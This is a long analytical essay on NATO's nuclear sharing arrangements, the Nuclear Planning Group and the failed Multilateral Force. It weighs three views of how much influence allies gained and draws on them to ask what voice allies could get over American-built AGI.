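# NATO nuclear sharing and the Nuclear Planning Group as models for allied voice over American AGI

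## NATO's nuclear arrangements and the question about American AGI

NATO is a military alliance of thirty-two countries, founded in 1949, whose members have promised to defend any member that is attacked. Three members, the United States, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. The rest depend mainly on the American arsenal to deter an attack, and since the 1950s the United States has given them some part in that arsenal's role in Europe. Several allied air forces train to drop American nuclear bombs. Allied defence ministers settle nuclear policy in a committee called the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), but the American president still decides whether to use the American weapons.

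Officials and scholars disagree about how much influence the allies gained from NATO's nuclear arrangements, and their disagreement now bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as the best human experts. If Americans build AGI, allied governments would depend on a powerful technology they do not own and live with decisions that others make about it. NATO's non-nuclear members have been in that position with American nuclear weapons for about seventy years.

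### How nuclear sharing works

*Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) defines nuclear sharing as letting countries without nuclear weapons operate launchers that would deliver a nuclear power's weapons in war. In NATO today the launchers are fighter aircraft and the weapons are American B61 gravity bombs. The term is misleading because the United States does not hand over the bombs in peacetime, or the right to use them.

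The bombs sit in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* puts the total at about 100. The Federation of American Scientists estimates 100 to 120 and thinks Britain may have become a sixth host. At four of the bases that Kristensen and colleagues surveyed, a US Air Force squadron guards and maintains the bombs, but the host's own air force would deliver them.

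Before an allied pilot could use one in a war, several things would have to happen:

1. The president authorises release, which is the nuclear power's permission for NATO commanders to use its weapons.
2. The American squadron passes the bomb to the host's air force.
3. American codes open the electronic locks on the bomb, known as permissive action links.
4. The host's government lets its own pilots fly the mission.

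In 1962 General Maxwell Taylor, a senior military adviser to President Kennedy, distinguished the president's decision to release nuclear weapons from a further decision to use them. He noted that NATO had never officially defined how it would make the second decision. This account comes from *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of NATO's Cold War planning for decisions on nuclear use.

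The authority to use American nuclear weapons belongs to the president alone, who may consult others or delegate it to subordinates, as The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains. NATO's own statements are less clear. NATO says that the allies keep "political control" of all aspects of its nuclear deterrence, and that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe. A 2022 NATO factsheet went further and said a nuclear mission required explicit approval by the NPG, as well as authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that such consultation would hold up in an actual conflict, and they point out that NATO owns no nuclear weapons and so cannot launch any. The most natural way to reconcile these statements is to read "political control" as control over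 policy, with the president deciding whether to use any given American bomb.

The NPG mainly deals with policy. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, every ally except France belongs to it, and members decide by consensus on doctrine, planning, exercises and the alliance's forces. NATO now describes it as the forum for crisis and war as well. During the Cold War it handled only peacetime planning, and a commander's request to use nuclear weapons would have gone to other NATO bodies and to national governments.

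### Why allies wanted a voice

An ally that relies on a stronger protector has reason to fear both abandonment, in which the protector fails to help it when needed, and entrapment, in which the protector drags it into a war it does not want. Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) builds a theory of alliances on these two concepts, and credits the terms to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum.

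NATO's members had reason for both fears early on. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, European governments could see that Soviet missiles would soon reach American cities, and they wondered whether a president would still use nuclear weapons on Europe's behalf. A few years earlier, during the Korean War, American officials had spoken of using atomic bombs, and the British feared that the Soviet Union would respond in Europe, perhaps with atomic attacks on Britain. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, describes British governments pressing in those years for a formal agreement on prior consultation, and American governments determined to keep the decision to themselves.

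Snyder expected allies' fear of abandonment to fall as their fear of entrapment rose, and vice versa, since a protector eager to fight is unlikely to abandon them. Betts (2025), in *Nervous Allies and Trump*, argues that the two fears can be equally strong when a president bullies allies and adversaries alike. Betts also finds that European policymakers worried more about abandonment and wanted NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first to be believable, while the public worried more about entrapment and was markedly anti-nuclear. A government might not even welcome a voice in nuclear decisions. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government worried that Danes would press it hard to say no if they learned their country could influence a nuclear decision.

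Each fear calls for a different kind of control. Positive control is the assured ability to have a weapon used when one wants it used. Around 1960, West German pilots on alert sat in aircraft already loaded with American nuclear bombs, and little could have stopped them from taking off without American permission. West Germany therefore had some positive control over those bombs, though nobody had officially meant to grant it. Negative control is the assured ability to stop a weapon from being used. The coded locks that the United States began fitting in the 1960s are a simple example, because an ally cannot set off a locked bomb. Military writers have sometimes blurred the two terms, and Betts's definitions are clearer.

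As Betts puts it, neither kind of control can be at its maximum without limiting the other. If Germany can fire a bomb whatever Washington thinks, Washington has no veto over it, and the reverse is also true. Adding more allies makes this worse. NATO had fifteen members in the early 1960s, and giving each a veto would have let any one of them block a nuclear strike. A veto that protected Norway from entrapment could have left Germany abandoned. West German officials expected a delayed decision to mean fighting, and then nuclear strikes, deep inside Germany, so they saw advantages in leaving the decision to Washington, provided that Washington consulted them first.

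### Five levels of voice

"Consultation" can mean anything from a phone call after the event to a real share in the decision, so it is more useful to separate five levels, from weakest to strongest, each with a nuclear example.

1. Being informed. The ally learns what the protector has decided. In 1945 American officials told the British that they had decided to use the atomic bomb on Japan.
2. Being heard. The ally gives its view before the decision, and the protector remains free to ignore it. Under an agreement that dates from 1971, the British prime minister had to consult the West German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but did not need the chancellor's consent.
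3. Shaping rules in advance. The ally helps to write the policy that will guide a later decision. In 1969 NATO adopted provisional guidelines on the first use of nuclear weapons in a war, and a declassified memorandum by William P. Rogers, the US secretary of state, covers the European effort to draft them.
4. Holding a veto. The ally can block an action. Italy obtained a dual-key arrangement, under which a weapon fires only if both the United States and the host act, for the American Jupiter missiles on its soil. It then pressed for the same right over all American nuclear weapons in Italy until Washington gave way.
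5. Deciding jointly. The two governments settle the question together before either acts. When the United States supplied Thor missiles to Britain in 1958, the agreement published by the UK government (1958) made launching them "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments".

The top two levels are close. Either government could stop a Thor launch, so joint decision included a veto, but it also added a duty to deliberate and a procedure for doing so. *A matter of joint decision*, a study of the Anglo-American procedures, traces them to the Murphy-Dean agreement of June 1958. According to an American summary from 1961, the president and the prime minister would speak to each other personally. Britain still could not make the United States fire. The warheads stayed in American custody, as the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, told Parliament (Hansard, 1958). The agreement also did not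 cover American weapons stationed elsewhere.

A few people proposed going further. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that five NATO members decide by majority vote whether to use a common missile force in wartime, which would have let three non-nuclear countries outvote the United States and Britain. That would have given allies positive control, and Washington never came near to accepting it.

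An ally's level of voice in practice can differ from the level an agreement sets on paper. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 barred Britain and the United States from using the bomb against others without each other's consent, yet the British were only informed about Hiroshima. Britain raised no objection, and it is debatable whether an objection would have changed anything. The level also depends on the decision. Allies in today's NPG help set policy by consensus, but when a president is considering the use of a particular weapon, they can expect at most to be heard.

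### Chronology

- September 1954: The first American theatre nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a European battlefield, arrive in Europe.
- December 1957: NATO agrees that the United States will keep stocks of warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in war.
- May 1962: Ministers meeting in Athens adopt the first guidelines on consulting before nuclear use, which the communiqué from NATO (1962) mentions only in general terms.
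- December 1966: NATO creates the NPG, which first meets in Washington the following April.
- 1967: NATO adopts flexible response, a strategy of meeting an attack at the level needed and escalating deliberately if that fails.
- 1969: NATO adopts its provisional guidelines on first use.
- 1979: Allies take the "dual-track" decision, which Chatham House's *NATO nuclear policy* (2021) describes as pairing new missiles in five European countries with an offer of arms talks.
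- 1987: The United States and the Soviet Union agree to scrap their medium-range missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.
- 1991–92: The United States withdraws its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons from Europe and leaves about 700 bombs, down from a peak of more than 7,000 weapons in 1971.
- June 2026: NPG ministers commit themselves to modernising NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthening its planning, in a statement from NATO (2026). A senior official called it the first of its kind since 2007, according to the UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*.

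### The question about American AGI

"American AGI" means AGI built in the United States and controlled either by the US government or by American companies subject to that government's powers. The definition includes companies because American companies now hold the strongest AI models in existence, usually called frontier AI. They have not released all of these models, so an allied government may be affected by one that its own experts have never tested. Belgium's defence minister knows where the American nuclear bombs in Belgium are, but an allied government may not know that such a model exists, since a company can deploy it (put it to work) entirely internally.

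The old fears of abandonment and entrapment both carry over. An ally whose economy or armed forces come to rely on an American model could be abandoned, losing access in a dispute or having to wait behind other users in an emergency. It could also be entrapped, suffering the consequences of a deployment it would have refused, such as an accident or an arms race with China. Positive control would mean assured use of the model, and negative control an assured ability to stop others from deploying it. The single moment of nuclear release has no obvious counterpart. Building a model, using it in-house, selling access and cutting off a customer are separate decisions, which different people may make, and an ally could have a different level of voice over each.

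The question is what level of voice allies could realistically get over each of these decisions, and whether NATO's experience is a good guide. There are three competing views of that experience.

- Consultation gave allies real influence, because the NPG let them help to write the policy under which American weapons would be used, a claim that NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), an anniversary collection of documents, makes for the whole of the group's first fifty years.
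- The arrangements were mostly symbolic, because, as Betts argues, they neither let an ally use the weapons if Washington held back nor let it stop Washington from escalating.
- Allies need a share of ownership or a capability of their own, as Britain and France have with their nuclear forces, because a voice that depends on the protector's goodwill can disappear along with it.

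## First view: consultation gave allies real influence

People who think consultation worked accept that the president kept the decision to use American weapons. They claim only that ministers who saw American plans, and met regularly to argue about them, could change the policy on those weapons. This is the third level on the five-level scale, shaping rules in advance, and allies did it mainly through the NPG.

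### From McNamara's proposal to the first meeting

In the early 1960s NATO took small steps to bring allies into nuclear planning. It opened the nuclear planning staff at its European military headquarters, until then American and British, to officers from other countries. It also put allied officers on a liaison team at the American bomber command in Omaha, and a Belgian general became nuclear deputy to NATO's top commander in Europe. Hughes (1966), the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, judged in a secret paper, *The Special Committee*, that none of this had led to meaningful consultation or given West Germany a special role. Hughes considered West Germany's role the heart of the problem.

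On 31 May 1965 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, suggested to NATO's defence ministers that four or five of them form a committee. It would study how allies could take a larger part in planning for nuclear forces, including America's long-range ones, and how to improve communications so governments could consult in a crisis. He had not described the idea to the other governments beforehand. American officials presented it as an addition to the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of missile ships jointly owned by several allies, which was still under negotiation. France saw no use in the committee and stayed out.

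Ten ministers attended the first meeting of this Special Committee in November 1965, chaired by Manlio Brosio, NATO's Italian secretary general. They set up three working groups. The one on nuclear planning had only five members (the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey), and McNamara chaired it. It met four times between February and September 1966, discussed long-range strategic weapons and then shorter-range tactical ones, and finally recommended a permanent body.

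NATO's defence ministers accepted the recommendation in December 1966 and created two bodies. The Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee dealt with policy and was open to every ally. Under it, the NPG was to do the detailed work. Its seven members were at first the five from the working group plus Canada and the Netherlands.

The NPG met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. According to its communiqué, which NATO has reprinted, McNamara led a discussion of strategic forces and missile defence, and reported on American approaches to the Soviet Union about slowing the arms race. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, led the discussion of tactical weapons. Turkey's minister, Ahmet Topaloglu, led on atomic demolition munitions, which are nuclear charges that defenders would set off on the ground to block an invasion. West Germany's minister, Gerhard Schröder, led on the role of countries that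 host nuclear weapons. The ministers agreed that NATO had enough strategic and tactical weapons, and commissioned studies of the harder questions, including how NATO might use the tactical ones.

They also noted that the new group let governments "exert a direct influence on nuclear planning in the Alliance". This is the first view, but it comes from the members of a body that was two days old. The agenda is somewhat better evidence, because two countries that could expect nuclear explosions on their own soil in a war were leading the discussions that concerned them most.

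### The machinery

The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats on the NPG. Other eligible allies took turns in the remaining three, usually for a year. The rotation ended in 1979, when all members taking part in NATO's nuclear work could attend at the same time. The parent committee fell out of use, although NATO never formally abolished it.

Defence ministers cannot do much detailed work in a two-day meeting, so officials do most of it. Allied ambassadors to NATO, formally called permanent representatives, can meet as the NPG between ministerial sessions. Below them, officials from the national delegations form the NPG Staff Group, which prepares the meetings and sees that governments carry out what ministers decide. The United States chairs a High Level Group of senior policy officials from the capitals, which advises on policy, planning and the size and type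 of forces.

The American chair matters because much of the information comes from the Americans. Declassified papers from NATO (1981) show that the High Level Group's chairman, Richard Perle, sent every delegation a secret assessment of the threat and announced a review of NATO's theatre nuclear forces. A small ally could hardly have produced such an assessment alone, and could not easily have checked one.

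For forty years the public also saw some of the results. Alberque writes in *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués* that ministers issued a communiqué after every meeting from April 1967 to June 2007, and that all members agreed on each text. Denmark and Greece sometimes insisted on reservations, so outsiders could tell when a government had dissented.

### How a seat could change a decision

On this view, consultation gave allies influence first by giving them information, because a minister who does not know what American planners intend can express worry but cannot object to anything in particular. Kamp (2025), in *What If the USA Closes Its Nuclear Umbrella Over Europe?*, recalls that the United States at first told its allies little, and that they pressed harder for information as more American weapons arrived. In the NPG, Americans discussed sensitive subjects with allies, including targeting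 and whether and how to consult them before using a weapon. Hughes thought McNamara's working group had already succeeded in exposing a few allies to the realities of nuclear planning.

Regular meetings, with studies in between, also bring out objections early. Objections are easier to accommodate while officials are still drafting than after a president has announced a policy. Allies had previously done without such meetings. In July 1965 the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, discussed a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Four Western governments were negotiating in Geneva and briefing the Council once a fortnight. *North Atlantic Council Meetings on Non-Proliferation 1964/1965* records the West German representative's complaint that this arrangement was inadequate. The meeting had left him no time even to explain why his government wanted a particular clause.

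Consultation gives allies influence only if Washington is willing to adjust, and the same negotiations show how that could happen. Britain's draft treaty seemed to forbid any group of states from controlling nuclear weapons together, while Canada's did not address the question. West Germany wanted to leave room for a future European nuclear force. The American representative told the Council that any draft had to keep the alliance together, and promised particular attention to West German views.

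Three weeks later the United States proposed a compromise that would let an international organisation control nuclear weapons if the total number of nuclear powers did not rise. In practice a European force could have met that condition only by taking over the British or French arsenal. In September the West German representative called the American draft an important contribution and asked that nobody weaken it.

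West Germany also wanted NATO to settle its own nuclear arrangements before anyone signed a non-proliferation treaty. The other allies would not delay the treaty, but the NPG still came first, in 1966, and the treaty followed in 1968. Kieninger (2020), in *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation*, goes further and treats West Germany's part in nuclear sharing as a precondition for the treaty.

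The seat may not have produced this apparent influence. The treaty depended on non-nuclear countries giving up the right to acquire the bomb, and West Germany's agreement mattered most in Europe. Consultation gave its representative a place to say what his government wanted in return for signing, but he might have got much less with the same seat if he had no signature to withhold.

### What historians have concluded

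Several historians judge that allies gained some influence. Kieninger writes that the NPG gave West Germany "a greater voice" in decisions on nuclear use while closing off the option of a nuclear force of its own. But he supports this with NATO's collection of documents on the first meeting, which can show what ministers hoped for but not what they later achieved. Macintyre's *NATO nuclear strategy and the adoption of 'flexible response'* more specifically credits Britain and West Germany together with influencing the guidance on tactical nuclear weapons. Britain had its own nuclear weapons, so this example does not cleanly show what a non-nuclear ally could achieve with a seat in the group.

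Santin, working from NATO's archives and the papers of Secretary General Brosio, finds that Brosio advanced his own ideas on the tactical use of nuclear weapons within the young NPG, despite American dissent. Brosio had no weapons or army, so this is a purer case of influence through argument. He also had doubts about the group.

Helga Haftendorn's *NATO and the Nuclear Revolution* (1996) places the NPG within a wider crisis that peaked in 1966, when President de Gaulle pulled France out of NATO's military command. According to the publisher's summary on AbeBooks, the allies agreed on a new strategy, force planning and the stationing of troops. Because these negotiations overlapped, it is hard to tell how much nuclear consultation contributed to the settlement. On arms control more broadly, a 2021 study from IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, finds that NATO helped shape many decisions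 but had a mixed record because its influence was limited.

Much of the other scholarship has gaps in its evidence. Paul Buteux's *The Politics of Nuclear Consultation in NATO* and a RAND report by Michael Legge, a British defence official, both date from 1983, and Ivo Daalder's *The Nature and Practice of Flexible Response* from 1991. But NATO's own papers on the NPG's first meeting became eligible for release only in 2017, when they turned fifty. Timothy Sayle's *A Nuclear Education* (2020) uses extensive archives, but as *No Annihilation Without Representation* points out, it stops with the group's creation in 1966, so it cannot settle what members did with their seats afterwards.

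Kamp, writing for the German Council on Foreign Relations, gives the plainest recent endorsement, calling the NPG a positive example of exchange between nuclear and non-nuclear countries over several decades. But he also says the Europeans wanted to know about numbers and scenarios, since they would suffer the consequences, and were not trying to take part in decisions on nuclear weapons. A group can succeed by that standard without an ally ever changing an American policy.

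### Telling influence from agreement

NATO works by consensus, so allies agreed to nearly every NPG decision. They could have agreed because they persuaded the Americans, because the Americans persuaded them, or because everyone already wanted the same thing. Only the first of these is allied influence. McNamara's group was partly meant to teach allies about nuclear war, and if that teaching succeeded, it would also have led to agreement.

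Better evidence of influence would include:

- an American position on paper from before the discussion, and an allied position that differed from it
- an outcome closer to the ally's position, on a point that Washington cared about
- internal American documents that give the ally's objection as the reason for the change, since a government may flatter its allies in public
- a change in actual war plans or weapons, beyond the wording of a communiqué
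- a comparison with similar allies who had no seat, or with similar questions that the group never discussed

The first NPG meeting provides almost no evidence of allied influence. Ministers found the existing forces adequate, which one would expect whether or not they had any influence. The 1965 treaty draft is better evidence, because the allies' differences are on record and the compromise addressed them. But the competing texts were British and Canadian, so it is unclear how far the Americans had to change their position. The 1969 guidelines on nuclear use and the 1979 decision on new missiles are more promising tests, because allies were working on American policy itself.

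These tests can also miss influence. American officials who expect West Germany to reject an idea may never propose it, which leaves no objection for historians to find. Frequent meetings make such reactions easier to predict. So the record probably understates allied influence, though nobody can say by how much.

Allied satisfaction is weak evidence of influence. Just before the Rome meeting that recommended a permanent body, Hughes considered whether such a body would satisfy the Europeans. He thought it would probably give the Germans a sufficiently greater "sense of participation" and the prestige of belonging to NATO's only formal inner circle. West German pressure for shared ownership of nuclear weapons had fallen since the spring of 1965. But Hughes attributed this partly to a reduced fear of war and the poor reception of the Multilateral Force, so West Germany could have become less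 demanding without gaining any influence.

The same difficulty affects testimony from today's allies. *Still a useful myth?* (Desmaele, 2025) draws on parliamentary records and interviews with officials to study why American bombs remain in Europe. A Belgian defence official told parliament in 2019 that taking part had helped Belgium gain a privileged position for expressing its views. Desmaele accepts that host countries get regular access to American officials, but considers it unclear whether they have real influence over American nuclear policy. Washington can also use the same meetings to influence its allies' policies on deterrence and disarmament. The Belgian evidence supports the second level of voice, being heard, but not the third.

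### What this view implies for AI

Kamp treats the NPG as a model that could work elsewhere. If America withdrew its protection, he suggests, France and Britain could share nuclear information with other European allies in a similar group, again without joint decisions. He does not discuss AI, but the first view extends to it fairly naturally. On this view, allied governments should seek a permanent committee of ministers that receives secret briefings on the strongest American models, including unreleased ones, with officials working between meetings. They should have it running before Washington settles its deployment rules, and leave the final decision with the Americans.

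On this view, an ally that uses its bargaining power to seek a veto will probably get neither the veto nor the briefings. The 1965 negotiations suggest that allies would do best to ask for a seat while Washington still needs something from them, since West Germany got a hearing when the United States needed its signature.

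## Second view: the arrangements were mostly symbolic

Betts argues that nuclear sharing "matters little beyond symbolism for solidarity" as long as the country supplying the weapons can block their use. Allies trained to drop American bombs and sat on nuclear committees, but in Betts's view none of this changed who could start a nuclear war.

A disagreement illustrates his point. Suppose that in 1970 the Soviet army had invaded West Germany, and the chancellor wanted a nuclear strike but the president refused. The American bombs meant for German aircraft would have stayed locked. If instead the president had wanted to strike and the chancellor had objected, the chancellor could have kept German pilots on the ground, but the president could still have used American bombers and submarines. Sharing would not have given the chancellor his way in either case.

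Better engineering could not have solved this, because if one side is sure it can use a weapon, the other cannot be sure it can veto that use. Betts thinks NATO came closest to real sharing in the late 1950s, before the coded locks, and sees no lobby for returning to that arrangement.

Allied ministers knew that the United States had the final say. Harold Watkinson, Britain's defence minister, told Parliament that the president had "the ultimate decision over all American nuclear weapons" and had pledged to consult only as far as time allowed (Hansard, 1962).

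Betts treats consultation as symbolic too, citing the Nuclear Consultation Group of the United States and South Korea, which he compares to NATO's NPG. His argument is weaker here because he judges an arrangement by who controls the launch, whereas the first view is about the policy that governments write beforehand. He mentions the NPG only in passing and does not examine whether its members changed American plans, so a reader could accept everything he writes about launch authority and still think the NPG was useful. His case is much stronger for schemes that promised allies a share in the launch decision, the most ambitious of which was the Multilateral Force.

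### The Multilateral Force

The idea grew out of Europe's doubts about American protection after Sputnik. According to the archive's summary of Hilsman's *European Attitudes on Independent Nuclear Capability* (1962), a State Department intelligence report, those doubts led General Lauris Norstad, then NATO's top commander in Europe, to propose a medium-range missile force under NATO control. Norstad and President Eisenhower hoped to make the alliance collectively "the fourth atomic power". In 1960 officials considered putting 300 Polaris missiles, which were designed for submarines, under the North Atlantic Council.

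President Kennedy's administration preferred tighter American control but still had to satisfy worried allies. The plan that emerged was the jointly owned fleet, with crews from several countries. It was partly aimed at West Germany, which might otherwise want its own bomb. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from February 1962, NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, describes to Kennedy a growing German sense of military strength, the beginnings of a wave of nationalism, and widespread uncertainty about American policy.

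An editorial note to Bundy's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) includes a second-hand report that Kennedy was "still deeply worried" about the project, mainly that it might collapse and discredit the United States. In July he asked the Pentagon to study putting a mixed crew on a ship or ships in the American Sixth Fleet. According to Bundy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253* (1963), the trial would test whether mixed crews worked and show that Washington was still interested.

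The military case for the fleet was weak. Surface ships gave Europeans the largest role, but they were easier for the Soviet Union to attack than submarines. The fleet would also have been too small to carry out a whole war plan, so Europe would still have depended on the main American arsenal. Betts thinks the project survived for several years because it was politically useful. Diplomats could show they took nuclear sharing seriously as long as they never reached a final decision, which would have exposed the project's weakness.

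### Who could fire it

That choice was about who could order a launch. In early 1963, as Kennedy prepared to send Ambassador Livingston Merchant to sound out European governments, Merchant advised him that the United States did not yet need to give up its veto and could insist on unanimity, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*.

One American memorandum on the proposed force contains a fuller case for unanimity. Members could decide matters other than firing without a unanimous vote, and could reopen even the unanimity rule as they gained experience. The memorandum also defends the veto as good for Europe, on the grounds that giving it up would start moves to push the Americans out.

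Unanimity would have let each member block the fleet from firing but not make it fire. For a West German government afraid of abandonment, this would have added very little, since a president unwilling to fire American missiles would hardly agree to fire the joint ones. A government afraid of entrapment would have gained a veto over a small fleet, while the president kept sole authority over the much larger force outside it.

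The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had made both points in 1961, in a passage that Betts quotes. He wrote that joint control gave "no assurance that the NATO strike force will itself respond". It also could not assure anyone that the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers, would hold back.

Dropping the American veto would have solved the first problem, but it would have let other governments start a nuclear war on America's behalf, so strategists began to design voting rules.

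### Votes in place of vetoes

In 1954 Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, had suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". By 1963 Knorr was writing about "no annihilation without representation", which is a much larger demand. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, the history that borrows his phrase, sets out his formula for a NATO missile force:

- In peacetime, all fifteen members would decide by consensus.
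- In wartime, five members would decide whether to fire, by majority vote.

The formula removed the problem of fifteen vetoes. Decisions required a majority of five votes, so three governments could approve a strike and no single government could block one.

The drawback was that the United States lost its veto as well. Five members can form ten different majorities of three, and four of those exclude the United States. Only one of the four also excludes Britain, so the three non-nuclear members could have overruled both nuclear powers only by voting together.

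Washington could not accept this. A Soviet government hit by NATO missiles would have had every reason to retaliate against the United States, whichever way the Americans had voted. American law was another obstacle. In 1965 the American delegate told the North Atlantic Council that US atomic energy legislation made it clear that no non-nuclear country would gain the power to fire weapons in a multilateral force.

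The formula had drawbacks for Europeans as well. Ten of the fifteen allies would have had no vote once a war began. West Germany, even with one of the five seats, could have been outvoted by allies who chose to hold fire while Soviet troops crossed its territory, or to launch nuclear strikes there. It already feared both outcomes, and they would now have depended on its neighbours' votes as well as Washington's.

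Other proposals faced the same difficulty. After retiring, Norstad suggested that the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and possibly two rotating members decide by majority, with a dissenter free to withhold any nuclear forces it had not already committed to NATO. Stikker listed weighted voting and a decision by a smaller group of countries as options, but the United States would accept neither.

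American officials did not reject such ideas outright. In February 1962 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Stikker that the decision "essentially rests with the US", but that Washington would look sympathetically at any alternative the allies could agree on. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Stikker had just told Rusk that he did not expect agreement on any of the decision-making ideas he had listed, so the offer, though probably sincere, carried little risk.

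### Why Washington let it drop

By 1964 the force had few committed supporters. Britain proposed a rival scheme, also with mixed crews, in *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (1964). At the Geneva disarmament talks that July, the Soviet delegate reviewed the NATO countries one by one and concluded that only the United States and West Germany had really decided to create the force. The American delegate replied that this misrepresented the situation.

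In December President Johnson ordered American officials not to press for a binding agreement without his specific instructions. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) also states that the United States was not seeking to force its views on any European nation. Talks continued for a while, but without American pressure the project faded, and NATO turned to consultation.

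The Soviet Union had meanwhile made the force an obstacle to the non-proliferation treaty. The United States answered that the force would give no non-nuclear country access to nuclear weapons, as NATO's *North Atlantic Council meetings on Non-Proliferation 1964/1965* records. This weakens the claim that the scheme offered real sharing, because Washington was reassuring Moscow that West Germany would get almost nothing while offering the same scheme to West Germany as a share in nuclear defence. In July 1965 the Norwegian representative suggested that an organisation with a different name might better serve the force's purpose of sharing nuclear responsibility.

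Still, Soviet opposition suggests that the force was not purely symbolic. Moscow may have expected the United States to eventually lose its veto over the joint fleet, and the American memorandum's remark about reopening the unanimity rule shows that this worry had some basis. The American assurance also left room for allies to share in a joint decision, because it ruled out only a non-nuclear country's power to fire by itself.

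### Whether the symbols had effects

Defenders of nuclear sharing can reply that even a symbolic arrangement may change what governments do. If West Germany felt included, it had less reason to build a bomb, and that alone made NATO's arrangements worth having.

Betts partly agrees. He counts sharing among the reasons no NATO member besides Britain and France built a nuclear force, but he gives the Multilateral Force little credit. He thinks it may have dampened interest among Europeans with "superficial ideas about strategy", but that other American pressures did more to dissuade their governments.

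Later events support his doubt. In a 1976 essay, reprinted in the same volume as Sokolski's commentary *Timely Warnings Still*, Wohlstetter recalled that officials in the late 1950s had predicted a West German bomb in the early 1960s unless NATO created a multilateral force. NATO did not create one, and West Germany still did not build a bomb. Wohlstetter thought such forecasts had ignored the cost and risk of a weapons programme and how alliances and guarantees reduced demand for one. This does not entirely settle the matter, because West Germany spent those years negotiating over a shared force and then got a seat in the NPG. The prospect of inclusion may have been enough to dissuade it from building a bomb.

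South Korea had no NATO-style sharing arrangement, which makes it a useful comparison. President Park Chung-hee secretly began a nuclear programme in 1971, the year the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. The Ford administration later stopped the weapons research by combining pressure with an offer to keep a joint military organisation that it had planned to abolish. The Carter administration also reversed a plan to withdraw the remaining division. In Betts's account, American pressure and a visible military commitment produced the nuclear restraint that defenders of sharing credit to sharing.

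He similarly argues that NATO's non-nuclear members stopped complaining about their lack of control after the 1960s mainly because American troops had become a permanent presence and war seemed less likely. If he is right, the allies' satisfaction shows that they trusted the United States and is weak evidence of what nuclear sharing gave them.

Symbolic arrangements also depend on people not examining them closely. Betts discusses a survey of South Korean elites in which many of those who opposed a national bomb preferred sharing, with South Korean aircraft or missiles and "dual control" of the weapons. If dual control means that either government can veto their use, it would protect South Korea from a reckless American president but not from one who was unwilling to defend it. Betts expects support for sharing to weaken once people see this. He thinks symbolic coordination can hide the problem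 as long as trust in the United States falls no further, so it would fail when allies most needed it.

### The conclusion for AI

Betts does not discuss AI, but his argument suggests two questions for any scheme that promises allies a share in American AGI. Could an ally use the model even if Washington refused? Could it stop the United States from deploying that model or another one like it? If the answer to both is no, the scheme is symbolic in his sense, even if ministers meet often.

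A jointly owned AGI project could easily repeat the problems of the Multilateral Force. Several allies might pay for a data centre in Europe and run an American model there, with each government, including Washington, able to block its use. A European government could lose access to the model whenever Washington objected. Its own veto would cover only the joint model, so American companies could still deploy stronger ones at home. Wohlstetter's complaint about the NATO strike force would apply almost unchanged.

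An ally with its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, would have positive control. But the United States could no longer be sure of stopping that copy from being used. On this view, American officials would resist giving the ally a copy for much the same reason that they resisted Knorr's five votes.

Shared vetoes make more sense when the aim is to prevent something from being used, because delay then does no harm. In 1992, according to Sokolski, Wohlstetter proposed securing the Soviet nuclear weapons left in Ukraine and giving several countries, starting with Ukraine, Russia and the United States, a veto over Ukraine's ability to regain access to them. Allies could ask for a similar veto over an AI model that everyone agreed was too dangerous to run, but that would give them no say over the models Washington wanted to use.

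Someone who accepts this view would still take a seat on an allied AI committee, because it requires little of them and may be pleasant to have. But they would not give up anything valuable for it, and they would assume in their planning that Washington could cut off access, or deploy a model over allied objections, at a critical moment.

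## Third view: allies need a share of ownership or a capability of their own

An ally that fears losing access to American AGI at a critical moment can try to own something that Washington cannot take back. People who hold the third view think this is the only dependable source of voice. They propose that allies either buy a voting share of the project that builds AGI or build it themselves. The case for this view rests largely on what Britain and France gained by building their own nuclear weapons.

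### Second centres of decision

Britain and France can each decide on a nuclear strike without Washington, so strategists call them "second centres" of nuclear decision-making. Denis Healey defended Britain's Polaris missile submarines in the 1960s by arguing that an alliance deters far better when more than one government could decide to use nuclear weapons first.

Hoell (2026), in *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, divides the argument into four claims:

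- Complication. An attacker has to guess how several governments would respond. It might bet that an American president would hold back, but a British prime minister would have more directly at stake.
- Survivability. An attacker that destroyed one country's nuclear forces would still face another's.
- Targeting. An ally can aim at whatever threatens it most. In the 1950s Britain wanted its bombers to cover 40 Soviet air bases, because the Soviet Union could attack Britain fastest from there.
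- Hedging. An ally has some insurance if its protector abandons it.

An ally does not need an arsenal as large as America's for any of this. In a secret 1978 study of the British deterrent, Anthony Duff and Ronald Mason reasoned that the Soviet Union would gain less by eliminating Britain than by eliminating the United States, so Britain could deter it with a smaller threat. French leaders reasoned similarly, and in the 1960s President de Gaulle wanted to be able to hit 20 to 40 Soviet cities.

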